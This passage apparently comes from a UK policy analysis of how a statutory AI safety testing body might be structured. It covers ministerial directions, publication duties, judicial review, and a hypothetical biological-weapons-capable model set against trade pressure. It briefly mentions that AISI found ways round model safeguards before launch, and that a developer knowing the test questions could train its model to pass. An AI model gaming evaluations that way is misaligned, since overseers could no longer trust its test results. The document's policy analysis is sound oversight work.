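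A new statement of priorities would take too long to help the minister, because Ofcom's took more than seven months. An existing statement might help if it included a line about supporting Britain's "technology partnerships", which the chair could cite when agreeing to wait.

Under package C, the minister could direct the body not to publish findings about any foreign developer while Britain was negotiating with that developer's home government. Growth and competitiveness would be among the Act's purposes, so the direction would probably survive a challenge under the *Padfield* rule.

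Secrecy is the main obstacle to a challenge under any of the packages, because people cannot sue over a report they have never heard of. Claimants must normally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months, although a judge can extend the time. The report might come out after ten weeks, leaving claimants little to gain except a declaration that the delay was unlawful.

The body would know about the request straight away. If the Act gave it separate legal personality, it could take the minister to court over an unlawful direction, which AISI cannot do today. But a chair who needed that minister's support for another term might well decide not to sue.

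A statutory duty to publish findings within 60 days of finishing a test would help more than switching between the packages. All three provide that the body "may" publish. Under a duty, the chair could not agree to wait ten weeks, and a general direction could not override the deadline. The Act would still need exceptions for dangerous details and unfixed faults, and Parliament would have to make clear that the deadline applied despite clause A3.

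### If the body can only test and advise

Without a power to stop releases, the body could not keep the biological weapons model off the market under any package. The developer would decide whether to release it, unless ministers had powers of their own. Smith reads the new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as letting the government require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Tarassenko suggested that ministers could use Henry VIII powers to act on an independent institute's advice. In either case, the developer would take its threat about the data centres to ministers.

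The objective would still affect how the body gave its warning. Under package A, it would have to give the warning it thought would protect people best, so it could hardly send only a private note to the developer. Under package B, it might tell only the security agencies. Under package C, it could delay a public warning until the investment was safe.

Peers have already argued about a real case that resembles the invented one in some ways, in an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief. One peer said AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, and that some of these could reveal instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model "regardless" and that AISI needed a power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models and that the government had given companies advice.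 The invented case is more serious, because getting round a safeguard does not prove that the instructions would work. But AISI could not have stopped the launch even if the instructions did work.

Courts would be less likely to intervene over advice, because advice does not take away anyone's legal rights. A developer that shared its models voluntarily would have a simpler remedy than going to court, because it could insist on confidentiality beforehand or refuse to share its next model. Even under package A, the body would have to consider whether it would lose access to later models if it published an alarming report. That could be a genuine safety reason to say less, but the body could also easily use it as an excuse.

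Advice would carry more weight if developers had legal duties. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggests a statutory duty on them to prevent harm. A developer that released a model after reading the body's report on it could not claim that it had not known about the danger. Victims or prosecutors might rely on the report in court, and the body would not need to ban anything.

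The trade case would change much less. The minister wants the body to stay silent, and a purely advisory body can do that as easily as a regulator. It might even find it easier, because nobody would expect a decision to follow the test. A body that could stop releases would have to explain why it had left a model with a known fault on the market. If it banned the model, it would have to notify the developer, which would probably tell its own government. But that government could also ask a body with this power to approve the model, as well as stay silent about its faults.

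### The same cases under the existing drafts

Under ControlAI's bill, the home secretary could give an emergency direction if a model's ability to develop biological weapons "independently" threatened British security. This would depend on whether the model or its user did most of the work. The definition of "independently" covers a model that tells a person what to do at each step, so it could include one that guides a beginner. It might not include one that saved a skilled scientist six months, although that scientist could be more dangerous than the beginner.

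In the trade case, ControlAI's bill would not provide an independent chair who could refuse the minister's request. If inspectors had tested the model, the home secretary could disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions" that he or she considered necessary for the purposes of the Act. This secrecy is meant to stop developers from learning how the tests work, which is reasonable because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But it would also let the home secretary withhold an awkward result from the public without anyone else's approval.

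Holmes's AI Authority would probably not have made either discovery, because it would not test models. If another organisation sent it the results, it could pass them to the relevant regulators and would have to consider both safety and competitiveness. The minister could not direct the Authority but might be able to dissolve it, and the chair would be aware of that when dealing with the minister.

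Tarassenko's version has one advantage over packages A, B and C in the trade case, because his institute would advise Parliament as well as the government. If the Act made that a duty, the institute could give its finding to a select committee while the talks continued, in private if necessary, and the minister would have to explain to MPs why the public should wait.
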